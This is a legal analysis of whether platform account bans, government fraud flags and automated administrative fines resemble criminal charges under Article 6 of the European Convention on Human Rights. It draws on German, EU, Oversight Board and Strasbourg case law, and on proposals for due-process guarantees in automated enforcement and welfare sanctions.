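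The leading case began in 2006, when a sixteen-year-old Bayern Munich supporter attended an away football match at Duisburg and fans of the two clubs fought afterwards. Police detained about fifty people, including him, to establish their identities, and prosecutors investigated him on suspicion of rioting. The Duisburg club then banned him from every stadium in Germany until June 2008. It could do so because the clubs had authorised one another to impose such bans on behalf of all. Prosecutors later dropped the case because they considered any guilt minor, but Duisburg kept the ban without hearing him. Bayern expelled him and cancelled his season ticket.

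The banned fan lost at every level, but the Federal Constitutional Court's *Decision in “Stadium Ban” proceedings clarifies the indirect horizontal effects* (2018) explains why a club is not free to ban whomever it likes. People may normally choose whom they contract with and whom they allow on their property. But a club that opens its matches to a mass audience, without selecting who may come, takes on a special responsibility if exclusion would seriously affect someone's ability to take part in social life. It then needs factual reasons for a ban. It must make reasonable efforts to establish what happened, in principle hear the person beforehand (or afterwards in justified cases), and give reasons on request so that the person can go to court. The judges attached these minimum standards to exclusions that have "punitive effects" in practice.

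The rest of the decision offers little support for criminal-style guarantees. The club could ban the fan without proving an offence if it had a well-founded concern about future disturbances, based on specific and proven facts. It could rely at first on the prosecutors' investigation, as long as it checked that the allegations were plausible. The end of that investigation did not help the fan, because he had knowingly spent time with a group prone to violence. He did not get his hearing before the ban, but the judges accepted the later court proceedings as a substitute. The local police chief had suggested the ban, yet the Court treated the matter as a dispute between private parties, so a suggestion from the state may change little.

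Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, applied similar standards to a platform on 29 July 2021. Facebook had deleted posts by two users as hate speech and suspended their accounts. Reuters' *Top German court strikes down Facebook rules on hate speech* (2021) and UK Human Rights Blog's *Germany’s federal court declares Facebook’s hate speech curbs to be in breach* (2021) presented the outcome as a defeat for the company. Bitkom (2021), the German digital industry association, saw it as largely a victory and stressed that a network may set rules that go beyond criminal law, and may remove posts and block accounts when users break them. A Bundestag research paper on the case law agrees that networks may set such rules, provided that they inform users and let them reply.

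Germany's Federal Supreme Court found Facebook's rules ineffective because of the procedure attached to them. According to *Federal Supreme Court finds Facebook terms of use ineffective* (Etteldorf, 2021), the company had not committed to telling users about a deleted post, at least afterwards, or to warning them before it blocked an account. In both situations it had to give its reasons, let the user respond, and then decide again. A platform may therefore delete a post first and explain later, but it must normally hear from the user before it suspends an account, whereas automated enforcement usually suspends first.

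European Union law now has its own general rule, Article 14(4) of the Digital Services Act, which requires online services to be diligent, objective and proportionate when they enforce the restrictions in their terms, with "due regard" to users' fundamental rights under the EU Charter. Quintais and colleagues conclude that this could, in principle, give those rights indirect horizontal effect between platforms and users throughout the EU. They also think it will achieve little unless regulators and courts define "due regard" clearly, and they ask whether platforms might use the provision to legitimise what they already do. The Act also has separate, more specific rules on notice and appeals.

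Article 14(4) covers only restrictions on the use of a service in respect of information that users provide. That clearly includes a suspension for abusive posts, but the wording fits less well when an account is accused of belonging to a bot network, as in Dunnagan's case. The Act does not cover a bank that freezes a customer's card. The Charter's presumption of innocence applies to people who "have been charged", and Article 14(4) does not turn a breach of terms into a charge.

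Husovec describes the Act as a limit on how companies interpret their rules. It leaves them largely free to decide what the rules are, so a platform that loses a dispute over a vague clause can rewrite the clause. Criminal law also differs here, because a legislature has to change an offence and a government that loses a prosecution can't rewrite the law as quickly.

### Dependence and freedom of contract

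If the law mostly requires only fair civil procedure, the remaining case for criminal-style guarantees rests on analogy. Its supporters start from the user's dependence on the platform. Quintais and colleagues argue that contract law treats the two as equals who could negotiate or go elsewhere, but that most users have to accept the rules of a company with far more bargaining power. Scale also multiplies any mistakes. Husovec cites figures that put Facebook's removals at 914.5 million pieces of content in three months.

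Defenders of freedom of contract reply that people can leave. Husovec gives the example of video creators who left the streaming site Twitch in large numbers over its policies on moderation and advertising. But he also reports legal scholar Kate Klonick's objection that social networks complement each other more than they replace each other, so having several does not give users a real choice between sets of rules. Email users can also change provider, but in July 2023 Apple Mail and Gmail accounted for 87 per cent of the market for email clients, and a sender whom those two wrongly treat as a spammer has trouble reaching anybody. Changing provider does not help the sender, because the recipients would have to move as well.

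The companies have better arguments than users' freedom to leave. A platform's owners have rights too, and a German appeal court in Nuremberg has treated a platform's guidelines as an exercise of its occupational freedom. Freedom of association is at stake when a forum's members want to decide who belongs. Reddit depends on unpaid moderators, and many would give up if they had to prove an accusation before removing a troll. It is also dangerous to ask the state to supervise private decisions about speech, because a government that can dictate whom a platform must readmit gains a good deal of control over it. Florida and Texas passed laws to stop large networks from moderating according to viewpoint, and Husovec regards such laws as an example of taking too much power away from companies.

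The Constitutional Court's approach in the stadium case deals with most of this. It keeps freedom of contract as the starting point and imposes duties only where someone has opened a service to the general public and exclusion seriously harms the excluded person. A hobby forum could still remove people without explanation, but Google could not, at least for a main account that holds someone's correspondence and photographs. Dunnagan, who lost a secondary account for a day, might have had a weak claim even under this test. Courts would have to draw the line case by case, which would be a real burden for companies that operate in many countries, but large firms already have to live with that kind of uncertainty under competition law.

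Dependence alone does not justify criminal-style guarantees, however. A company with a captive market could also harm users by raising prices or shutting down a service, and no one would think they needed a presumption of innocence. The parallel with a criminal trial depends on the accusation. Someone who loses an account because the company says they cheated has a reason to demand evidence, unlike a customer whose product was discontinued. The German judges came close to this view when they tied the right to be heard to decisions with punitive effects, although they then let the club justify its ban by pointing to future risk.

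## Is an account ban a punishment or a precaution?

A company that bans a user may be punishing a breach of its rules or, like the Duisburg football club, protecting others from what that user might do next. Under the Engel criteria, a punitive sanction tends to fall under the criminal limb of Article 6, while a preventive measure usually does not. Most account bans serve both aims, and companies have little reason to say which matters more.

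The best-documented example is *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures*, which the Oversight Board published on 4 June 2026. Meta created the Board to review its moderation of Facebook and Instagram. The Board has taken cases since 2020, mostly about individual posts, although it ruled on Meta's suspension of Donald Trump in 2021. The 2026 decision was its first on a permanently disabled account.

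### A ban for threats against a journalist

In 2025 Meta disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Its owner had twice posted a picture of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. In another post he insulted her and claimed, without evidence, that she had had sex with a public figure. Meta also showed the Oversight Board a post that used an anti-gay slur against politicians and another that called for the deportation of a couple photographed in an apparent sex act on public transport.

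Meta did nothing about the threats until the journalist complained to employees she happened to know, who had the account reviewed twice. After the first review, Meta removed the insulting post and recorded a strike. Meta noticed the two bullseye pictures only in the second review, and then disabled the account and others linked to the same man.

The Board agreed with the ban. It regarded the pictures as credible threats to shoot the journalist and as encouragement for his followers to do the same. She told the Board that he had a history of violence and had stalked her offline. The Board also considered his many earlier strikes, since warnings had evidently not changed his behaviour, but did not treat them as decisive. It concluded that a permanent ban was the least intrusive way to keep her safe.

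These reasons are mainly about prevention. But the Board added that Meta should take a "robust and deterrent position" against such abuse, and the Strasbourg Court counts deterrence as a typical purpose of a penalty. The Board did not need to choose between prevention and punishment, because the international free expression standards it applied require a restriction to be necessary and proportionate in either case.

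### Strikes and immediate bans

One way Meta bans accounts is through a strike system. When Meta removes a post, it may record a strike against the account. The first strike usually brings only a warning, and later ones bring restrictions. Meta disables an account that reaches a set number of strikes, with a separate threshold for severe violations. Strikes expire after a year. For most violations, Meta records no strike if the post is more than 90 days old, but for severe violations the limit is four years.

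Meta can also ban an account immediately for a single "egregious" violation, which the Board calls "one and done". This covers child sexual exploitation, credible threats of serious violence, and some activity involving drugs or human exploitation. Meta assesses threats and similar safety risks case by case, using factors such as "user behavior and recent activity". The Board thought these factors were so open-ended that two reviewers could reach different results on the same facts. It also found it hard to tell an egregious violation from one that only earns a severe strike. According to one of Meta's public pages, a user could face a 30-day posting restriction after five strikes; according to another, after ten.

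The man who threatened the journalist had not quite reached the strike threshold, so Meta banned him immediately and cited his strikes as a further reason.

His case also exposed a gap in Instagram's penalties. Meta can suspend a Facebook account for longer and longer periods, but it does not suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules. The only restriction it imposes on Instagram before a ban is to stop the user from broadcasting live, which it had done to the man ten times, seven of them for 30 days. This penalty has no effect on users with 1,000 or fewer followers, who cannot broadcast live anyway, and means little to someone who breaks the rules in ordinary posts. The digital-rights organisation SMEX points out that Meta's public explanation of its penalties never mentioned that Instagram has no suspensions.

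The Board suggested a read-only mode, in which users could open their accounts but not post for a set period. For egregious violations with mitigating factors, it suggested a long suspension with a fixed end. It recommended both on grounds of proportionality, but they also help show whether a ban is a punishment or a precaution. If a company mainly wants to stop further threats, it can do so the same day by blocking new posts. If it moves straight from restricting live video to a permanent account ban, it has to explain what purpose the additional harm to the user serves.

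### What users told the Board, and what Meta has done since

The Board received more than 750 eligible comments, mostly from users who said they did not understand their bans or thought the reasons were wrong. Many said Meta had accused them of posting child sexual exploitation content when they had posted nothing of the kind. Others had lost their accounts after strangers took them over, or could not appeal or download their data. Because these people chose to write in, their comments cannot show how often Meta is wrong.

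One commenter, an American named Levi Beers, wrote on the Oversight Board's page for the case that Meta had disabled his account in January 2026 and rejected his only request for review. He didn't know why, but guessed that it was because of an advocacy group he had run on Facebook, which had been inactive since about 2018. He had received no reference number, so nobody outside the automated process could trace the decision.

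The Board responded with principles addressed to all social media companies:

- Companies should publish clear rules on which violations lead to graduated penalties and which to an immediate ban, including the number of strikes at each step.
- Users should learn which rule they broke, whether a government asked for the review, and what part automation played. They should still have access to this information after losing the account.
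- Users should be able to give written reasons for an appeal. Running the same decision through the same automated process again does not count as an effective appeal, and companies should prioritise human review in borderline cases.
- Companies should report how many accounts they disable, separating immediate bans from those that follow accumulated strikes.
- They should share information about accounts that make credible threats of serious violence.

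The Board made no formal recommendations because the case was a pilot, although SMEX's commentary describes the Board's criticisms as recommendations. Meta must answer formal recommendations within 60 days, so in this case it did not have to respond. After the decision, the Board's timeline still listed Meta's implementation as "upcoming". Meta had launched an AI support assistant earlier in the year, and Board member Michael McConnell, in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, credited it with helping users see why Meta had removed a post and how to appeal.

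Later reports suggest that the assistant has not solved the problem. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that Meta was still deleting accounts by mistake and that users could often appeal only to more AI. In September a Toronto woman, Jasmine Ault, lost a Facebook profile she had kept for 20 years. Meta closed her appeal within minutes without telling her which rule she had broken, according to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), which draws on Canadian press reports. When journalists asked about her, Meta referred them to a blog post about support that included news of the assistant.

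On 2 December the Board took up another disabled Instagram account, with a profile picture showing Romanian fascist and authoritarian leaders and a racial slur in its name (Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026)). This time it may issue formal recommendations. The case could also be a better test of whether a ban is a punishment or a precaution, because an offensive profile does not obviously put a particular person in danger.

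### If a public authority ran the same scheme

Meta is a private company, so Article 6 does not govern its bans. If a public authority ran a network with Meta's rules and penalties, and national law classed the bans as administrative, judges would have to consider the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty.

The nature of the offence depends partly on whether the rule applies to everyone or only to a closed group. People choose to sign up to Instagram, as the farmer in *Bonda* chose to apply for aid, but they take on none of the special duties of the lawyer in *Müller-Hartburg*. Because Instagram has billions of account holders, they are better compared to drivers.

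Whether a platform rule resembles general law or a club rule probably depends on what it forbids, not on how many users it binds. A rule against death threats or child abuse material repeats what criminal law already forbids to everybody, and it protects the same interests, so an authority could not plausibly call it internal discipline. A rule against nudity is more like a club rule, because it governs behaviour on only one network and adults may lawfully publish nude pictures elsewhere. The same terms can therefore contain both kinds of rule.

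The European Court of Human Rights does not apply this distinction strictly. In *Ali Rıza* it treated even match-fixing as a disciplinary matter. Under the Court's guide, a state may also use disciplinary proceedings for a "mixed" offence, which is both a crime and a breach of discipline. The Court only checks that these proceedings do not intrude improperly on criminal law. Still, a user accused of threatening to kill someone has a stronger claim to the criminal limb than a user accused of posting a naked picture.

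### A ban after accumulated strikes

Penalty points for drivers are the closest match to a strike system, and the European Court of Human Rights has treated them in two ways that are hard to reconcile.

In *Malige v. France* (1998), police had recorded a motorcyclist at 172 kilometres an hour where the limit was 110. A court fined him and disqualified him for fifteen days. The offence also carried an automatic loss of four of the twelve points on his licence, which the French government called purely preventive. The Strasbourg Court reasoned that a driver who lost points could eventually lose the licence, which is very useful in everyday life and at work. It concluded that the deduction was partly preventive but also punitive and deterrent, so the criminal limb applied.

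In *Matijašić v. Croatia* (2021), the police banned a man from driving for twelve months after he collected nine points for speeding within two years. He complained that the ban punished him again for the same offences. The Court found that the ban was not a penalty because it followed automatically from the points, nobody reassessed his guilt, and its main aim was road safety.

Under the two rulings, losing points is a punishment because it may lead to losing the right to drive, but losing the right to drive because of the points is a precaution. The *Matijašić* decision does not mention *Malige*. In *Matijašić*, the court also took automatic application as a sign of prevention, whereas in *Malige* the automatic link to a conviction helped make the deduction a penalty. If a court relied on *Matijašić*, an authority could make its bans look less criminal by leaving the last step to software.

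*Matijašić* is the more recent decision and the closer one on its facts, so an authority would certainly rely on it. But the Croatian ban ended after a year, and every point followed a final finding of guilt, whereas a strike may rest only on a classifier's output. Meta also lets strikes expire after a year, presumably because an old violation is weak evidence of what someone will do now, yet a ban based on those strikes is permanent. An authority that did the same would find it hard to argue that it was only managing a current risk.

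Even if the ban counted as criminal, the authority might not need to hold a trial before imposing it. Malige lost his case because the criminal courts had already examined the speeding, which was the only fact in dispute. France had a system for warning drivers, when it recorded an offence, that they could lose points if convicted. Drivers could regain points by going three years without another such offence or by taking a course.

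In a strike system, the protection has to come early. A user has little reason to contest a first strike that carries no penalty, and by the time of the ban it may be too late to find the evidence. Every strike notice should therefore include the number of strikes that leads to a ban. Otherwise, an authority could not fairly treat the user's silence as an admission.

### An immediate ban for a threat or alleged abuse material

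An immediate ban does not rest on a series of earlier findings. The nearest precedent is *Seražin v. Croatia* (2018). In 2012, a court convicted a supporter of the football club Dinamo Zagreb of hooliganism and banned him from the club's matches for a year. The police obtained a further one-year ban in 2014 and another in 2015, under a separate power that required no conviction, only "information of previous unlawful conduct".

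The Strasbourg Court compared the two kinds of match ban in Croatian law. It accepted that the ban imposed after a conviction was a sanction, but found that the ban imposed by the police was preventive because it did not depend on a prosecution, lasted at most a year, and was meant to protect other spectators. The Court acknowledged that the supporter might well have felt punished, as he also had to report to a police station around every match.

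The Court counted the lower standard of proof as a sign that the measure was not a penalty. Oddly, this means that the less an authority has to prove, the fewer protections the accused person gets. In this case, the police report behind the 2015 ban covered a series of arrests, one of which had ended in an acquittal for lack of evidence.

Italian police supervision follows the same logic with heavier restrictions. In *Raimondo v. Italy* (1994), concerning a man suspected of links to the Mafia, the Strasbourg Court held that supervision was not comparable to a criminal sanction because it was designed to prevent offences. Italian courts had distinguished responding to an offence already committed from reducing the risk of future ones, and concluded that the presumption of innocence did not apply to preventive measures. But they required these measures to rest on objectively established facts,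 not mere suspicion, and the person could contest them in court.

The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights confirmed in *De Tommaso v. Italy* (2017) that the criminal limb did not cover supervision. The man under supervision could not leave his district, go out at night, attend public meetings or use a mobile phone. The Court applied the civil limb instead, because the restrictions affected his personal rights. It held that he should have had a public hearing, since the judges had to assess his character and how dangerous he was. It also found the law behind the measure too vague for people to foresee whom it covered and what it required. The Oversight Board has much the same complaint about the phrase "user behavior and recent activity".

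Five of the judges in *De Tommaso v. Italy* also noted that some of the offences held against the applicant were those of another man with the same name, a mistake familiar in automated matching. An appeal court cancelled his supervision after seven months, although the law gave it thirty days to decide. Some of the judges rejected the official label "preventive". Kūris (2017) put the word in quotation marks and agreed with a colleague that the measures were criminal in nature.

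These precedents suggest that a court would see an immediate ban for a threat as mainly preventive. In the Oversight Board's case, the pictures could be examined and an identifiable journalist was at risk. The Strasbourg Court has also treated the withdrawal of a weapons licence as preventive, and a large following can be similarly dangerous when used to incite violence. An authority would strengthen its position by limiting the ban's duration, as Croatia did.

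Alleged child abuse material is a harder case. Looking at the post can refute a false accusation of making a threat, but a user accused of sharing abuse material may not know which post was flagged. TechCrunch's *Meta's oversight board says account bans lack due process, transparency* describes a public relations professional whose ban notice cited no content and who had not posted for weeks. The only reason to think such a person dangerous is the accusation that they have already committed a serious crime, so banning them as a precaution in practice means deciding that they did it.

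A court that followed *Seražin* closely could still call the ban preventive, because it involves no conviction, fine or detention. That would be a poor result, because the supporter in *Seražin* already had at least one final conviction when the police made their first request, while the user's ban rests only on the authority's own suspicion. If the authority also reported the user to the police, the user would have a defendant's full rights in any resulting prosecution, but an acquittal would not automatically restore the account.

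### A lock on an apparently hijacked account

Locking an account to keep out a thief is the clearest example of a precaution. The platform is not accusing the owner of anything, and it should lift the lock as soon as the owner proves their identity.

The best comparison to an account ban is the immediate withdrawal of a driving licence. In *Escoubet v. Belgium* (1999), a prosecutor ordered the withdrawal of a man's licence on suspicion of drink-driving, and the man got it back after six days. According to a summary by the European Court of Human Rights, he complained that he could not appeal to a judicial body. The Court held that such a short measure, taken before any proceedings, did not amount to a criminal charge. It reached the same conclusion about a two-week ban in Austria and a six-month withdrawal for safety reasons in France.

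The licence withdrawals were temporary, and in *Escoubet* the driver could contest the accusation at a later criminal trial. A temporary account lock works the same way if someone then reviews what happened. An immediate permanent ban is different because no review follows unless the user manages to start one. The comparison therefore supports locking an account in an emergency, but not keeping it locked merely because no further procedure exists.

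An account lock can also become a punishment without anyone deciding that it should. Some of the Oversight Board's commenters said Meta had disabled their accounts for what intruders had posted. The company is then holding owners responsible for the intruders' conduct instead of protecting them from it. Google's notice in November 2026 also left it unclear whether the company was protecting the owner or holding the owner responsible, and an authority would have to make that clear.

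### How much does the user lose?

None of the three measures involves prison, so it is hard to classify them as criminal on severity alone. In *Seražin* the supporter could go to jail for defying the ban, but only after new proceedings, and the Court did not count that possibility. A ban from one network also leaves others open. The European Court of Human Rights' *Non bis in idem*, a factsheet on double punishment, describes an order that temporarily stopped people from setting up or managing new limited companies. The Court considered the order preventive and noted that they could still do business in other ways. The man who threatened the journalist went on posting elsewhere, though to a much smaller audience.

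Under *Malige*, the practical value of what someone loses can count toward treating a measure as a punishment. Small businesses can lose their livelihood with an account, as McConnell notes, and private users can lose contact with friends and family. For some people this is worse than a few months without a car. But after *Müller-Hartburg*, lost income would probably not be enough by itself.

Cutting a banned user off from their archive has no preventive value. Beers lost years of messages exchanged with his wife, and deleting them made nobody safer. An authority that wanted only to prevent harm could block new posts and let the user download everything except unlawful material. Withholding the user's other photographs and messages would be either a punishment or unjustified.

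The stigma of an abuse accusation is also a reason to treat the ban as a punishment. In *Gestur Jónsson* the Court thought it relevant that the fines did not appear on the lawyers' criminal records. A ban for child exploitation does not appear on a criminal record either, and the platform need not publish its reason. But friends and customers will ask why the account has vanished, and the user must either hide the accusation or repeat it. The harm comes from what the user is accused of, so a right to refute the accusation matters more than it would after a ban for spam.

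A ban's permanence is the strongest severity-based argument for calling it a punishment. In *Nilsson v. Sweden* (2005), the Court considered an eighteen-month withdrawal of a driving licence so significant that it could ordinarily count as a criminal sanction, whatever the context. The lifelong bar in *Xhoxhaj* is a counterexample, but the preventive bans in *Seražin* and *Matijašić* lasted a year at most, and the authorities in *Seražin* had to go back to a court for a second one. A public network could probably defend a one-year suspension of dangerous users as a precaution if it had to justify any extension with current evidence. It would have much more difficulty defending a lifetime ban that nobody ever reviews.

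## When does a fraud flag or an automated fine become a criminal charge?

Tax offices and welfare agencies are public bodies, so their fraud accusations don't face the obstacle that keeps most account bans outside Article 6. The difficulty is that claimants can lose their income several steps before anyone formally accuses them. An agency's software gives a claim a high risk score, an official opens an investigation, and the agency stops the payments. It may then demand money back, impose a fine and send the file to a prosecutor. The rights that come with the fine would often have been more useful earlier.

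The European Court of Human Rights uses the Engel criteria to determine whether an accusation is criminal, and other tests to determine when an accusation has begun.

### From risk score to repayment demand

In *Deweer v. Belgium* (1980), an inspector reported a butcher in Leuven for overcharging for pork. The prosecutor sent a letter ordering the shop to close until a court ruled or the butcher paid 10,000 Belgian francs to settle. He paid, so the case never went to trial. The Strasbourg Court looked at the substance of the letter instead of its form and treated it as a charge. *Eckle v. Germany* (1982) concerned a couple who complained that fraud proceedings against them had dragged on for many years, and the judges needed a date from which to count the delay. They defined a charge as an official notification of an alleged offence, and equated this with asking whether the suspect's situation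 had been "substantially affected".

A risk score meets neither test while it stays inside the agency, because nobody has notified the claimant of anything and the score has not yet changed their position. The European Court of Human Rights has also declined to treat general screening as an accusation. Its guide gives the examples of a traveller whom British officers questioned at the border without needing reasonable suspicion, and of detainees at Guantánamo whom French officials interviewed to gather intelligence.

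An investigation can amount to a charge. The Court treats people as charged once the authorities question them about their own suspected part in an offence, even if those people are officially witnesses. A routine request for bank statements sent to every claimant would not count, but an interview in which an official confronts one claimant about a concealed job may well count if a fine could follow.

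Stopping someone's payments plainly affects them, but the "substantially affected" test also requires an allegation of an offence. An agency that withholds money because a form is missing makes no such allegation. If it withholds the money because it suspects fraud, and tells the claimant so in writing, its letter starts to resemble the one in *Deweer*, which combined an accusation with immediate pressure on a man's livelihood. The comparison is imperfect because the Belgian prosecutor was offering to drop a prosecution, whereas a welfare agency may only be checking entitlement. Without the prospect of a penalty, a court would probably treat the case as a civil dispute. The Court has long accepted that disputes over social security and welfare payments can fall under the civil limb.

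A repayment demand is normally civil as well, because it only recovers money the agency should not have paid. It begins to look criminal when the agency demands more than it overpaid, as with the tax surcharges in *Bendenoun*.

The March 2026 judgment in *B.G. v. France* makes it harder for a state to divide a process into parts that each look harmless. The case concerned the *rappel à la loi*, a formal caution that French prosecutors could use to close a minor case without a trial. A sixteen-year-old girl had reported a fellow pupil for rape. The prosecutor dropped her complaint, and after the boy's mother accused her of lying, a prosecutor's delegate cautioned the girl for false accusation. According to *Alternatives to Prosecution without Due Process in B.G. v. France* (Katsogiannou, 2026), the record stated that she "had committed" the offence, although she had never admitted it and could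 not take the matter to a court. The authorities also entered her for five years in a police database that officials could consult when vetting people for some public jobs.

The French government described the caution as a mere warning, but the Court applied the criminal limb and found a violation. It treated the decision to drop the girl's complaint and the later caution as inseparable. The European Court of Human Rights' *Judgment concerning France* (2026) also emphasises this point. Katsogiannou thinks similar measures in other countries could survive if the accused has a real right to object and so obtain a full court hearing. For example, when the accused objects to a Dutch prosecutor's penalty order, the case moves to ordinary proceedings.

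A government fraud flag could therefore amount to a criminal charge, even without a fine, if an authority formally records that a named person committed an offence. A score that estimates an 80 per cent chance of fraud probably would not, since it attributes no guilt. That distinction matters less to the person affected. The Dutch tax administration kept a list, known as FSV, of more than 270,000 suspected fraudsters, and officials could refuse someone a payment plan because of it. Nobody had told many of these people that they were listed as suspects, so they had no notification to rely on. In 2022, the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €3.7 million over the list, under data protection law.

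### Even a small fine can be criminal

The law is clearest once an authority imposes a fine. In *Hüseyin Turan v. Turkey* (2008), the authorities fined a man for employing someone without declaring it to the social security office, and a Turkish court reviewed the fine without a hearing. The Strasbourg Court held that he had faced a criminal charge, although the fine was modest and Turkish law called it administrative. The fine did not compensate the social security office for a loss, so its purpose was to punish and deter. He won because he had been unable to get a hearing.

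The European Court of Human Rights' *Türkmen v. Türkiye* (2026) shows how firmly the Court now holds this view. The alcohol regulator had fined the owner of a liquor store in Ankara 50,000 lira, about €15,000 at the time, for selling four bottles of beer after hours. The government argued that the fine was meant only to deter, did not appear on a criminal record and could not be converted into imprisonment. The Court still applied the criminal limb, noting that it had already done so for Turkish fines under the laws on social security, mining, road traffic and associations, which were also aimed at specific groups.

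That remark weakens the closed-group argument. In *Müller-Hartburg* the Court gave weight to the rule binding only lawyers, but a rule for shopkeepers or mining companies also binds a limited group. The difference may be that a bar association maintains its own profession's standards, while a regulator of alcohol sales protects the public. *Türkmen* is a short judgment in which a committee of three judges applied settled case law, so one sentence in it is limited evidence of the Court's position. Still, a welfare agency would find it hard to argue that its fines are disciplinary on the ground that only claimants have to report their income.

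A severe penalty can lead to the same result, even when the fine is smaller than in *Türkmen*. Strasbourg Observers' *Remote Criminal Hearings and Article 6* (2026) discusses an Austrian administrative case in which a man was fined €6,000, plus €600 in costs, and faced more than five days in prison if he did not pay. The Court examined his video hearing under the criminal limb of Article 6 because the penalty was so severe.

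*Türkmen* is also relevant to the evidence behind an automated fine. The liquor store owner said his shop had been closed and that the alleged buyer had not signed the police report. Because the case rested entirely on what the officers said they had seen, the Court held that the Turkish judges should have heard him in person. It contrasted this with an earlier Slovenian case, where the evidence came from a speed-measuring device and an alcohol test, and the courts could decide without an oral hearing.

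The comparison with speed cameras helps only some of the authorities that fine people automatically. A speed camera measures the prohibited conduct itself, but software that compares a claimant's bank data with those of past fraudsters measures similarity, and the agency has to infer the offence from it. The software's output is closer to an officer's suspicion than to a reading on a device, even if it is a number.

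### Which penalties could software impose?

Hamuľáková and Horvat (2026), in *Umelá inteligencia a správne trestanie* ("Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Punishment"), try to define where automation is acceptable in Slovak law. They distinguish full automation, in which software makes a binding decision alone, from semi-automation, in which it proposes a decision and an official remains responsible. Their example of full automation is a system that generates and sends speeding fines from camera recordings. They consider full automation impossible or extremely rare under present law, so they limit their proposal to semi-automated penalties.

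Their main condition is that the facts must be beyond doubt. A photograph can show a speeding car or one without a motorway toll sticker, a public register can show that its roadworthiness test has expired, and a motion-triggered camera can catch someone dumping rubbish. If there is any doubt about the act or the person responsible, an official should conduct ordinary proceedings. Part of the reason is that a court would have to annul a penalty based on poorly established facts, and the authority would lose the time it had saved.

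They add several other conditions:

- The penalty should be a fixed sum, so that the software has no discretion over the amount and the authority does not have to justify it.
- The authority should not use the procedure against minors or people with limited legal capacity.
- The penalty notice should tell the recipient that the authority used AI.
- A recipient who objects should get a full procedure before a human official at the same authority.

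Other lawmakers share the concern behind the fixed sum. Germany's law on administrative procedure permits a fully automated decision only if a legal provision authorises it and the authority has no discretion or margin of judgment. Slovakia's Constitutional Court went further in 2021, requiring independent oversight of such technology before and after its use, for example by state bodies, certifiers, civil society or academics.

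Even a photograph of a speeding car may not show who was driving. Some countries deal with this by fining the registered owner, and in *Falk v. the Netherlands* (2004) the European Court of Human Rights accepted a Dutch rule of that kind. Under such a rule, the facts are beyond doubt only because the legislature has made liability depend on who owns the car rather than who drove it.

The most doubtful part of Hamuľáková and Horvat's proposal is dropping the usual rule that someone who challenges a penalty cannot end up worse off. The official who reopened the case could choose from a range of fines, perhaps with the original fine as the minimum. They want this to make people think before objecting and to get the public used to automated penalties. They admit it is controversial and would also accept introducing it later or not at all.

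*Deweer* is a good reason to choose their last option. The Court accepts that people may give up a trial, but only by a clear choice and with safeguards that match its importance. The Belgian butcher had not chosen freely, because he faced an immediate loss of business if he refused to pay. The judges thought the settlement's moderate price added to the pressure. The risk of a higher fine is much milder than the closure of a shop, and many systems give a discount for early payment without breaching the Convention. But only the right to object justifies letting software impose the penalty. A state that makes people pay more for objecting also loses its best source of information about the system's mistakes.

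### A fine for fraud and a cut for disobedience

The Court's firm position on fines has an odd result in welfare law, where agencies can take money away without fining anyone. *Fairness in welfare* (Spijkstra, 2025, European Journal of Social Security) examines the difference between fines and these other measures, using mainly Dutch examples.

Spijkstra distinguishes punitive sanctions from benefit sanctions. Agencies impose punitive sanctions when a claimant breaks a duty to provide information, for instance by inventing an illness or concealing income. These sanctions include administrative fines and criminal penalties, and the criminal limb covers both. Benefit sanctions reduce or stop payments when a claimant fails to cooperate, for instance by not applying for jobs, and they count as ordinary administration. The Dutch Participation Act, which governs social assistance, provides for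 the cut in Article 18 and the fine in Article 18a.

A measure with a milder legal label can be the harsher one. In one Dutch case, a claimant who had not met the work requirements lost the whole benefit for a month, starting the following month. In another, a claimant who had not reported all his stays abroad received a fine and had twelve months to pay it. Only the claimant who was fined had the rights of a defendant.

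British figures point the same way. *Universal Credit sanctions under scrutiny in new report* (Pickard-Whitehead, 2025) gives the median court fine in 2024 as £283 and the average benefit sanction for a claimant aged 25 or over as £524. Comparing a median with a mean may exaggerate the gap a little. The weekly amounts differ more sharply. A single claimant over 25 loses £91.70 a week under a sanction, the Big Issue reports, whereas the recommended instalment on a court fine for someone on benefits is £10 a week.

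Spijkstra does not argue that the Convention already requires equal treatment. The proposal is to extend guarantees by analogy: legislators, agencies and national courts could choose to apply them to benefit sanctions, for example through principles of good administration or when they assess proportionality. Three guarantees seem most useful to her:

- Under the presumption of innocence, the agency would have to prove that the claimant was at fault, and could not leave the claimant to disprove it. This matters more when software has selected the claimant for investigation.
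- Claimants would have a right to a free interpreter. In one Dutch case, an official had interviewed a Spanish speaker in Dutch and the agency suspended the benefit on the strength of that statement. A court found the decision carelessly prepared, but the claimant had to rely on a general principle because the right to an interpreter did not apply.
- Courts would have full jurisdiction, meaning the power to re-decide the facts, the law and the penalty. A judge could then ask whether losing a whole month's income was proportionate to a small lapse.

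Spijkstra expects legal aid to help less, because the right to a free lawyer does not usually apply in the early stages of administrative proceedings, and the Court has been most willing to require one where a person risks prison.

The article also considers objections. More hearings could overwhelm the courts, delay decisions and might make it harder for agencies to stop payments to people who are not entitled to them. Treating a missed appointment as quasi-criminal could add to the stigma of claiming benefits. Some guarantees would also fit badly. A right to silence, for example, makes little sense for someone who must report on their job search. Spijkstra replies that harsh penalties already criminalise small errors in practice, and that a state that attaches threats to duties should accept corresponding rights, even if this burdens the courts somewhat. The right to an interpreter is the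 most convincing example, because someone who doesn't understand Dutch needs one whether the agency is cutting their benefit or imposing a fine.

Dutch experience suggests that the guarantees have practical effects. The Netherlands introduced very strict fines for benefit fraud in 2013, and its highest social security court relied on guarantees like those in Article 6 to soften them. The court left benefit sanctions largely unchanged.

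Spijkstra may concede too much in accepting that benefit sanctions are not criminal charges. She notes that they depend on fault, that a public body enforces them, and that they protect public funds, all features the Strasbourg Court looks for when it assesses the nature of an offence. The best argument for her view comes from the EU Court in *Bonda*, which reasoned that the person loses only the prospect of future aid. That was more persuasive for a farmer's subsidy than it is for someone's only income.

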